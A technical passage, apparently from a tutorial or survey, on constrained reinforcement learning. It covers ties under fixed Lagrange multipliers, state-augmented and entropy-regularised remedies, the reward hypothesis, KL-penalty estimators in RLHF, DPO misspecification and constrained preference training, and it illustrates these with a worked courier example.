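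Ties can also disappear when the agent can trade reward against cost smoothly. Suppose the courier instead chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, which causes damage $x$ and earns $6+8x-4x^2$. The lowest speed still earns 6 and the highest 10. For a multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 8, the best speed is $1-\lambda/8$, so with a multiplier of 6 the only best speed is 0.25. A new courier trained on this modified reward would meet the limit.

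The tie can matter even in a large process. With one limit, some optimal policy randomises in only one state, but if that state is the junction where the courier chooses between the motorway and the back roads, that choice can determine most of the damage.

### Greedy policies and optimal policies

A policy is greedy if it takes only actions with the highest value. The earlier result of De Cooman and Suykens (their Theorem 5) is that the best constrained policy is greedy under the modified reward. In their closing remark on the theory, they also claim that policies that break the constraints can no longer be greedy, and that every greedy policy solves the constrained problem. Both claims are false in the courier example, because always driving fast is greedy under the modified reward but breaks the limit.

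The paper's appendix proves the theorem but not the remark. The proof uses complementary slackness to show that every action the best constrained policy takes has the highest modified value in its state. It then assumes that the policy takes every action with the highest modified value, although such an action can have zero probability. Even if that assumption held, the remark would not follow. The courier's best policy takes both actions, and both have the highest modified value, but the value function does not determine that it should take them in a ratio of one to three.

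The remark also covers bounds on action probabilities and transition costs. The courier is a counterexample for action probabilities too. Under a cap of 0.25 on fast driving, both actions are worth 7, so always driving fast is again greedy. Transition costs are different because they ban state-action pairs outright. If the multiplier on a banned pair is larger than necessary, the pair is strictly worse than the alternatives and every greedy policy avoids it. If the multiplier is only just large enough, a banned action can still tie with a permitted one.

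The error matters when someone trains a second agent on the final offsets from DualCRL. The frozen KL offsets discussed earlier fail for the same reason. The error does not invalidate DualCRL itself, which keeps updating the offsets while it trains the policy.

### The monitoring problem

The courier's modified reward at least shows that both actions are worth considering. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where the right weights remove all information about the task. A robot moves between a centre and two regions. From the centre it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, since the robot then spends a third of its time in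 each place.

With weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the two regions, the modified reward is 1 in the centre, $\lambda_1$ in the first region and $\lambda_2$ in the second, apart from a constant. The best behaviour depends on the weights:

| Weights | Best behaviour under the modified reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the centre at every chance, spending half the time there |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Stay in the first region for ever |
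| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Stay in the second region for ever |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything |

If the weights are equal and above 1, the robot goes to either region and stays there. The required policy is optimal only when $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, and then the robot earns 1 per step whatever it does. Finding the required policy among the optimal ones is therefore as hard as the original problem.

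No reward that depends only on the robot's present position and move can make the required behaviour the only optimal one. For any such reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and has no memory. A robot following that policy always leaves the centre for the same region, so it cannot keep visiting both.

A robot with memory, however, can spend a third of its time in each region and a third in the centre without randomising. For example, it can repeat a cycle of two steps in the first region, one in the centre, two in the second region and one in the centre. If the state records the robot's position in this cycle, a designer can reward each correct move.

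### Fixed multipliers in a changed environment

A tie leaves the new agent free to choose badly, and a change in the environment can break the tie in the wrong direction. Suppose the reward for fast driving rises from 10 to 12. With the multiplier fixed at 4, fast driving is worth 8 after the penalty and slow driving is worth 6, so the courier always drives fast. The multiplier would have to rise to 6 to make the courier indifferent again.

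| Change to fast driving | Multiplier the limit now needs | Best policy at a multiplier of 4 | Damage | Return | Best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 12 instead of 10 | 6 | always fast | 1 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Worth 9 instead of 10 | 3 | always slow | 0 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Damage of 2 instead of 1 | 2 | always slow | 0 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Damage of 0.5 instead of 1 | 8 | always fast | 0.5 | 10 | 8 |

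In the last row, the courier breaks the limit even though fast driving has become safer. The multiplier is the reward gained per unit of damage, and that ratio has doubled. The fixed penalty for damage is now too small, so the courier causes twice as much damage as the limit allows.

Changes in the dynamics have similar effects. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that the right weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. Multipliers from a simulator may therefore be wrong for the real robot, even if the reward, the costs and the limits are the same.

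Copying the constrained policy instead of its multipliers avoids the ties, but the copied policy can still break the limit when the environment changes. A courier that drives fast a fixed 25% of the time still meets the limit if fast driving becomes worth 12. But if fast driving starts to cause damage of 2, the same courier does 0.5 units of damage per step, twice the limit. To respond to such a change, the agent has to keep measuring the damage it does or be retrained.

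### Averaging the policies from training

As the multipliers cycled during training, the policies caused the right amount of damage on average, though no single policy did. The designer can keep the policies from many rounds and have the agent choose one at random at the start of each episode. Over many episodes, this mixture has the same average return and costs as the training cycle.

One objection, raised by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, is that a designer must store every policy produced during training, which for neural networks means many sets of weights. Averaging the weights does not solve this, because the network with the averaged weights generally does not behave like the average of the networks.

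They also object that the mixture meets the limit only on average over the random choice, and that any single policy in it may break the limit badly. The mixture from the courier's cycle behaves like the courier that tosses its coin once each morning, which does four times the permitted damage on a quarter of its days. Choosing a policy again at every step would fix this for the courier, but in a process with several states it can change the occupancy measure, as in the example of the hall and the office.

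A designer could instead record the behaviour of the whole mixture and train one network to imitate it. With enough data, weighted by the discount, the network approaches the policy obtained by division from the averaged occupancy measure. Any remaining imitation errors could still make the network violate the limit.

### A multiplier that keeps running

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes to treat the multiplier as part of the state. Training and use then become two separate stages:

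1. In training, sample many pairs of a state and a multiplier. Train one policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that maximises the modified reward for whichever multiplier it receives. The multiplier follows no update rule at this stage.
2. In use, start with a multiplier of zero and let the agent act for a fixed number of steps. Then raise or lower the multiplier according to the measured costs, as in the basic update, and repeat for as long as the agent runs.

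The multiplier acts as a memory because it is a running total of the courier's excess damage. When the total passes 4, the courier drives slowly until it has made up for the excess. If the multiplier updates after every step with a step size of 1, the courier ends up driving fast on every fourth step, much like the deterministic courier with a step counter.

The paper proves that, under strict feasibility and with unbiased cost measurements, the long-run average costs meet their limits with probability one and the expected long-run return is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best permitted return, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible violation in one step. For the courier, $B=0.75$, so the bound at a step size of 1 is 0.28. The actual loss is zero, because the cycle earns an average of $(10+6+6+6)/4=7$, which equals the best permitted return.

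A running multiplier can also adapt when the environment changes. Suppose the courier learned to drive fast whenever the multiplier is below 4, and nobody retrains it after fast driving becomes worth 12. The multiplier still rises after fast steps and falls after slow ones, so average damage returns to 0.25 and the courier earns 7.5. The courier reaches the best permitted return in every row of the table above. A larger system may fall short of that return, because its old policy may no longer be the best one for each multiplier. The limit still holds if high multipliers lead to behaviour that keeps costs below it in the new environment.

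The experiments in the paper keep the environment fixed. In one of them, a robot on a square field had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. After a million training iterations, the policy met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. This is good evidence that the method can satisfy several limits at once. We can learn little from it about the return, because the main reward was zero everywhere.

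The method has its own drawbacks. The network has to learn a whole family of policies, and the agent needs reliable cost measurements for as long as it is in use. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the agent may break the limit for a while, especially if the multiplier starts at zero.

### A policy that settles

Other remedies are meant to make the last policy from training usable on its own. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence because the guarantee applies to the last policy instead of the average.

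Szepesvári suggests reversing the usual speeds, so that the multiplier changes faster than the policy. He simulated an agent with two actions that earns −1 for the first and 0 for the second, but must take the first at least half the time. When the policy changed more slowly, the probability of the first action converged to one half. When the multiplier changed more slowly, the multiplier converged but the policy kept jumping between the extremes.

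With a slow policy, the multiplier reacts to each small violation before the policy has moved far. The policy then hovers around the limit, and stays closer to it as its steps shrink. Szepesvári says that nearly all papers with two time scales make the multiplier the slow variable, and that this cannot work. RCPO makes the multiplier slow and has a proof that its policy converges. Such proofs usually assume that the policy settles for each multiplier and changes smoothly as the multiplier does, which is false at a tie. Szepesvári's own proposal lacks a complete proof, and he worries that convergence is slow and oscillating even in such a simple example.

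An entropy bonus removes the tie itself. The earlier formula for the courier's best policy at a temperature of 1 extends to any temperature $\tau$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-4)/\tau}}.$$

Setting $p=0.25$ gives $\lambda=4+\tau\log 3$, or 5.10 at a temperature of 1. A new courier trained with this multiplier and this entropy bonus has exactly one best policy, which meets the limit. The designer must freeze only the multiplier, because freezing the entropy offsets too would bring the tie back.

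A higher temperature makes the courier's behaviour less sensitive to errors in the multiplier, but it can also reduce the reward. At a temperature of 0.1, the multiplier that keeps fast driving at 25% is 4.11, and setting it 0.1 too low makes the courier drive fast 48% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same error raises the share only to 27%. Now suppose the courier can also stand still, which earns nothing and does no damage. If the multiplier still keeps fast driving at 25%, the courier stands still 0.2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and earns 6.99. At a temperature of 4, it stands still 14% of the time and earns 6.18.

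Entropy regularisation doesn't protect against changes in the reward. If the multiplier stays fixed at 5.10 and the temperature is 1, a courier drives fast 71% of the time once fast driving becomes worth 12.

Lu and colleagues use the entropy bonus in an algorithm with guarantees for the last policy. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy on the modified reward plus an entropy bonus, measures the costs and updates the multipliers. After the last round, it fixes the multipliers and trains a single policy on the resulting reward plus the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, this last step would be the same procedure that fails for the courier.

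The faster version also shrinks each multiplier by a small proportion in every round, so the multipliers converge more quickly but end up slightly too low. If the shrinkage coefficient is $\mu$, the damage settles $\mu\lambda$ above the limit. For the courier at a temperature of 1 and $\mu=0.01$, the multiplier settles at 4.85 and the damage at 0.30. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit, or reduce $\mu$ and wait longer.

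Lu and colleagues count how many policy-gradient evaluations guarantee that both the loss of return and the violation of each limit are at most of order $\epsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds for the version with shrinkage are:

| Policy steps per multiplier update | Evaluations needed | Factor if $\epsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve each round accurately | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 |
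| One | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 |
| One, with a good initial policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 |
| Two, with a good initial policy | $1/\epsilon^{2.75}$ | 7 |

Unlike many earlier guarantees, these results do not assume that the agent can start in any state, which is rarely true in practice. They do require strict feasibility, and the rates in the table assume a finite process with exactly known action values. Lu and colleagues extend the last-policy guarantee to softmax policies built from fixed features, provided the features are expressive enough. These theorems do not cover deep networks that learn their own features.

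In a test with one state and two actions, much like the courier example, a standard method with multipliers kept oscillating, while the method with an entropy bonus converged to the best permitted policy. Final policies can therefore converge despite ties, but the guarantee depends on the entropy bonus and on choosing a temperature low enough for the required accuracy.

### Is every goal a reward?

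Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The failure of fixed multipliers seems to count against it. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for tasks with constraints on expected totals. He still recommends research on single rewards, because an algorithm can train on one weighted reward at a time while it keeps adjusting the weights.

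*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier challenge by Abel and colleagues (2021), who defined a goal as an ordering of policies. They showed that a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, cannot express every such ordering.

Ties can again cause the problem. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both. If "left, left" and "right, right" are both optimal from either junction, then left and right are both best actions at each junction, so "left, right" is optimal too. One reply is to add memory, so that the state at the second junction includes the first turn and a reward can penalise a mismatch. Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by specifying the policy. They argue that this leaves the agent little to work out, whereas intelligence should involve finding the behaviour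 that achieves a goal.

Skalse and Abate (2023) reach a similar negative result for tasks with several objectives, which a single Markov reward can express only in special cases. The courier example shows why a limit is usually not one of those cases. Any reward for fast and slow driving makes the return linear in $p$, so either the best policy is at one end or all policies tie. A designer could settle for a reward that puts the right policy at the top, even if it ranks the others incorrectly. This is sometimes possible, as with the courier that chooses its speed, but not for the original courier.

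Bowling and colleagues ask instead which goals a reward can express. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness.** The designer can compare any two distributions, though the result may be indifference.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
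- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee a utility $u$ for histories whose expected value represents the preference. A designer could then pay the agent the change in utility after each step, but calculating that payment might require the whole history. The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this need. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, whichever two histories they are. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions hold exactly when there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

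$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. The discount may differ from step to step, which lets one theorem cover discounted, episodic and average-reward tasks. The result also applies when a designer sees more than the agent does and sends it the reward, so a reward can reflect damage that the robot's own sensors miss.

A limit on expected damage violates independence. Under the limit of 0.25, the designer prefers a lottery with a 25% chance of a day of fast driving and a 75% chance of a day of slow driving to a certain slow day, because the lottery is permitted and earns 7 instead of 6. Independence would then require the designer to prefer a certain fast day to a certain slow one, but a certain fast day breaks the limit. Extra memory cannot remove this conflict, because preferences based on expected reward satisfy independence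 even when the reward depends on the whole history. The monitoring problem is easier in this respect because the robot can meet its requirement in every run.

A requirement with absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose a history that earns 10 is better than one that earns 6, and both are better than one that breaks a safety rule. Under continuity, the designer must accept some chance of breaking the rule in order to earn 10 instead of 6. If breaking the rule counts as −90, the designer would accept a chance of up to 4%. A designer who would accept no chance has a goal that no finite reward can express.

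A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a rational designer should satisfy both conditions, and that a limit is only a rough way to state how bad each unit of damage is. If each unit is a loss of 4 to the courier's owner, the two failures of the fixed multiplier disappear. The owner has no reason to care whether the courier drives fast or slowly, and when fast driving becomes worth 12, always driving fast is the right response. If the limit of 0.25 comes from a contract or a law, the owner does care, and the multiplier of 4 only describes how much reward the limit gave up per unit of damage avoided under the old conditions.

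## KL penalties and constraints in language-model training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This makes it a policy whose state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and whose action is the next token. Each transition adds that token to the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. For tasks such as mathematics, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

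Most of these methods include a KL penalty. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. According to *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), this is meant to keep the model from drifting too far and perhaps forgetting its language skills. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let

$$\ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The objective is the average of $r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y)$ over the model's own responses. Responses are finite, so there is usually no discounting.

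The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so $\ell(y)$ is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token. Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, its log ratios are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1. The modified rewards for the three tokens are then −0.03, +0.01 and 0.95.

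### The log ratio in the reward

The model's parameters affect the average of any function $f(y)$ in two ways. They change how often each response occurs, and they may also change $f$ itself:

$$\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)f(y)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,f(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)+\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla f(y).$$

If $f=r-\alpha\ell$, the second sum is $-\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\alpha\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The exact gradient is therefore

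$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient for the modified reward, with the offset treated as constant only within each gradient step. Freezing the offset for a whole run would bring back the ties described earlier. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) starts from this gradient formula to show that training slows down when the modified reward varies little between responses.

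In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) use the soft Bellman equation to train action values for tokens. They show that their method is equivalent, in a specific sense, to a version of PPO. On summarisation and dialogue, it matched PPO on the regularised objective, and another language model acting as judge chose its responses more often.

### The KL estimate as a loss

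Many programs instead estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate it automatically. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it computes only the second sum in the gradient formula, but the correct gradient of the KL divergence comes entirely from the first sum.

Three estimates are common, and practitioners call them $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$:

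$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence, but $k_2$ does not. Programmers often choose $k_3$ because it usually varies less between samples than $k_1$. Shao and colleagues also used $k_3$ in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm they introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic.

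Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the gradient of each KL estimate when it is used as a loss. Each gradient is a coefficient times $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Gradient descent lowers the probability of $y$ if the coefficient is positive and raises it if the coefficient is negative.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, while the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9. These are the same probabilities as in the courier example, with A as fast driving and B as slow. The true KL divergence of the model from the reference is 0.092 nats.

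| Estimate | Average value | Force on A | Force on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.092 | 1 | 1 |
| $k_2$ | 0.117 | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| $k_3$ | 0.092 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The correct gradient weights each token's $\nabla \log \pi$ by its log ratio, which is 0.92 for one token and −0.18 for the other. Differentiating $k_1$ gives both tokens the same weight, which lowers the probability of whichever one is sampled. Because the probabilities must sum to one, these changes average to zero and add only noise. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the correct weights, although $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence. Differentiating $k_3$ gives the weight $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, and the average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

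Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, describe the force from $k_3$ as a first-order approximation to the log ratio, accurate while the two policies are close. As a token becomes much more likely than under the reference, the log ratio keeps growing, but the force from $k_3$ never exceeds 1. The force is far too strong when a token becomes much rarer. If a token has probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.01 under the trained policy, the log ratio is −2.3, but the force from $k_3$ is −9.

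Tang and Munos also show that training with $k_3$ as a loss leads to a different optimal policy,

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\kappa-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\kappa$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the courier at a temperature of 3.64, this gives fast driving 35% of the time instead of 25%. At a temperature of 1, it gives 78% instead of 86%. Someone who switches from one form to the other therefore cannot correct for the difference by always raising the temperature, or by always lowering it.

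### Long responses and older samples

The result for $k_2$ holds if we treat the whole response as one action, as Liu and colleagues do in their proof. Many implementations instead apply the loss to each token separately. The gradient then leaves out a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so Tang and Munos call it a partial gradient. Neu and colleagues criticised A3C for a similar omission.

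Suppose an opening word leads to text on which the total log ratio between the model and the reference is 3. If the log ratio is in the reward, the opening word also receives the later penalty of $3\alpha$, so the model learns to avoid it. A separate loss for each token penalises the later tokens but not the word that led to them. The correct weight on each token is the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives a weight of this kind for GRPO.

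Summing over the vocabulary gives the exact KL divergence at a single position. To reduce computation, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums over only a chosen number of the most likely tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. The paper proves that this estimate's value and gradient are both correct on average at each position.

Large training systems often use responses from a slightly older version of the model, which makes the sampled averages wrong for the current one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights each form of the penalty needs in this case. One solution is to multiply the estimate $k$ by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then differentiate the product:

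$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\nabla\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,k(y)\Big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)\,k(y).$$

For both $k_1$ and $k_3$, the right-hand side is the full gradient of the divergence at that position. Even when the samples come from the current policy, so that the ratio equals 1, differentiating the ratio supplies the missing term. For a whole response, the ratios are multiplied together and their product can be very large, so a few samples may dominate the update.

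*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can sometimes make these long products of ratios unnecessary. Under the optimal policy, as noted earlier, every response to a prompt has the same modified reward. If the algorithm subtracts this common value as a baseline, every sample contributes zero to the update, whichever model produced it, so the optimal policy stays unchanged even if the samples are old. The average modified reward over a group of responses to the same prompt can serve as the baseline, because at the optimum it equals the common value. This does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

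### Effects measured in training

The most direct comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using fresh samples and temperatures from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | In the reward | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | stable | unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ | partial or complete collapse | stable |

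The instability with $k_1$ as a loss fits the theory, since that loss adds noise without any average pull towards the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to its bias and variance. The bias can cause a collapse because $k_3$ is never negative, so in the reward it penalises a token for being too rare as well as for being too common. A token with probability 0.01 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference receives a penalty of 6.7 times the temperature, which makes it rarer still. With $k_1$, it would receive a bonus.

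Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At a temperature of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms than with the other version on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relative improvements were 16% and 4%.

The results support putting $k_1$ in the reward by default, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the correct gradient. At the same temperature, the penalty differs in strength between the two versions, and lower temperatures gave better scores in both. A comparison at equal divergence from the reference would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the penalty's strength.

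Shah and colleagues also trained on samples that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. None of the versions of the penalty has an exact gradient in that setting. Still, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ as a loss both kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

Developers differ in whether and how they use the KL term. Liu and colleagues trace the practice of putting $k_1$ in the reward to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), and report that DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used GRPO with $k_3$ as a loss. They also report that DAPO, another training method, drops the KL term to improve performance, while ProRL uses $k_2$ as a loss and periodically resets the reference. These methods were published up to 2025, and the laboratories' newest models may use something else.

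### Direct preference optimisation

So far, the reward and the reference determined the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same relationship in the other direction. Solving the formula for the reweighted reference, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$, for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

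The first term is the KL offset with its sign reversed. The second depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect which response is better.

To learn from people's choices, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. Replacing the reward by the model's own log ratio gives a loss that needs neither a reward model nor new samples:

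$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\ell(y_w)-\alpha\,\ell(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is now the response that the person chose.

Suppose the courier's owner compares fast and slow days. With a reward gap of 4, the owner prefers the fast day 98.2% of the time. DPO fits this frequency when the two log ratios differ by $4/\alpha$. At a temperature of $\alpha = 3.64$, this triples the odds of driving fast, which raises the probability from 10% under the reference policy to 25%. Training on the reward gives the same policy.

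### When the model cannot represent the optimal policy

The formula for the reward holds for the optimal policy among *all* policies. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO both recover this policy with unlimited data and perfect training if their models can represent both it and the true reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it usually cannot represent the optimal policy exactly.

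*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then chooses the policy whose log ratios best fit the preference probabilities. The fit weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons were collected.

In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The model being trained has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

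Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets $\alpha\theta=1$. At a temperature of 10, $\theta$ is 0.1 and the probabilities become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The first response is now more likely than the second, which has a higher reward, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would move $\theta$ to about −0.04, which is the right direction. If the reward is known, maximising it with the KL penalty gives $\theta$ as about −0.05 and an average reward of 2.02, whatever the mix of comparisons.

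More data of the same kind would not fix this, since the example already assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the implied rewards can fit the data without distorting the policy. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Their analysis assumes a high temperature, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

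A larger model reduces this problem but may still be unable to match people's preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can produce these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates this error from the errors due to a small model or too little data. The same error affects RLHF when the reward model assigns one number to each response.

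### Constrained preference training

A developer may want to maximise one reward while keeping another above a minimum, for example to make responses safe without making them too unhelpful. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies this problem for a fixed set of comparisons. The method learns two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, from separate preference labels, then maximises $r_1$ with a KL penalty while requiring the average of $r_2$ to be at least $b$.

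With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the requirement, the modified reward is $r_1+\lambda r_2$, and the best policy has the usual form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\lambda\,r_2(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Only $\lambda$ is unknown, and it can be found by minimising the dual function $D(\lambda)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]-\lambda b$ over $\lambda\ge 0$. The slope of $D$ is the average of $r_2$ under $\pi_\lambda$ minus $b$. Its curvature is the average variance of $r_2$ within a prompt, divided by the temperature $\alpha$. Since variance is never negative, the slope never falls as $\lambda$ increases. If the requirement that $r_2$ average at least $b$ is not already met at $\lambda=0$, the correct $\lambda$ is the one that makes the slope zero.

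For the courier, let $r_2$ be minus the damage, with a temperature of 1 and a reference policy that drives fast 10% of the time. The correct multiplier is $4-\log 3\approx 2.90$. We can search for it between 0 and 8 by repeatedly testing the midpoint. With a multiplier of 4, the courier drives fast 10% of the time; with 2, 45%; with 3, 23%; and with 2.5, 33%. After six tests, the search has narrowed the range to between 2.875 and 3. A multiplier of 3 meets the limit, so it is safe to stop there. The KL term smooths out the kink in the courier's dual function.

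The learned rewards contain errors, so a policy that meets the requirement under the learned reward may not meet it under the true one. If the error in $r_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, raising the minimum by $\varepsilon$ guarantees the original requirement. Latham and Moharrami prove this for their midpoint search, which stops without returning a policy if it can't confirm that the stricter requirement is achievable. The guarantee covers the average over prompts, not each response.

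Comparisons also do not determine what the minimum $b$ means. Adding 5 to $r_2$ for every response leaves all the preferences unchanged but makes an absolute minimum easier to reach. A developer can avoid this by requiring an improvement over the reference policy instead, because any constant added to $r_2$ then cancels.

In a test on about 74,000 training comparisons, Latham and Moharrami maximised safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. The reference policy missed the minimum by 0.239. The trained policy missed it by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on about 7,000 test comparisons, and its safety score improved. All these scores came from the learned reward models, and the policy only chose between two existing responses per prompt. The test therefore shows that the search finds the multiplier, but it doesn't show that people would find the responses safer or more helpful.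 For freely written text, $Z_\lambda(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so a developer would have to approximate $\pi_\lambda$ by training.

### Normalisation and the effective multiplier

GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, the policy trains on

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

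This quantity is called the advantage. The KL loss is not divided by $\sigma_R$, so the effective temperature for that group is $\alpha\sigma_R$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.2 when 4% are. Relative to the KL penalty, the reward therefore counts about 2.5 times as much on the harder prompt.

A cost raises the same issue. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) sets out group normalisation and multipliers side by side for control tasks. If the program normalises reward and cost separately and then combines them with a multiplier $\lambda$, the result is

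$$\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\lambda\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}=\frac1{\sigma_R}\Big[(R_i-\bar R)-\lambda\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}(C_i-\bar C)\Big].$$

If the program normalises the reward $R$ and the cost $C$ separately before combining them, the effective multiplier is $\lambda\sigma_R/\sigma_C$. On a prompt where the standard deviations are 2 for the reward and 0.5 for the cost, a multiplier of 4 acts as $4\times 2/0.5=16$. On another prompt where both are 0.5, it acts as 4. If the program calculates $R-4C$ first and then normalises the result, the effective multiplier is 4 on both prompts.

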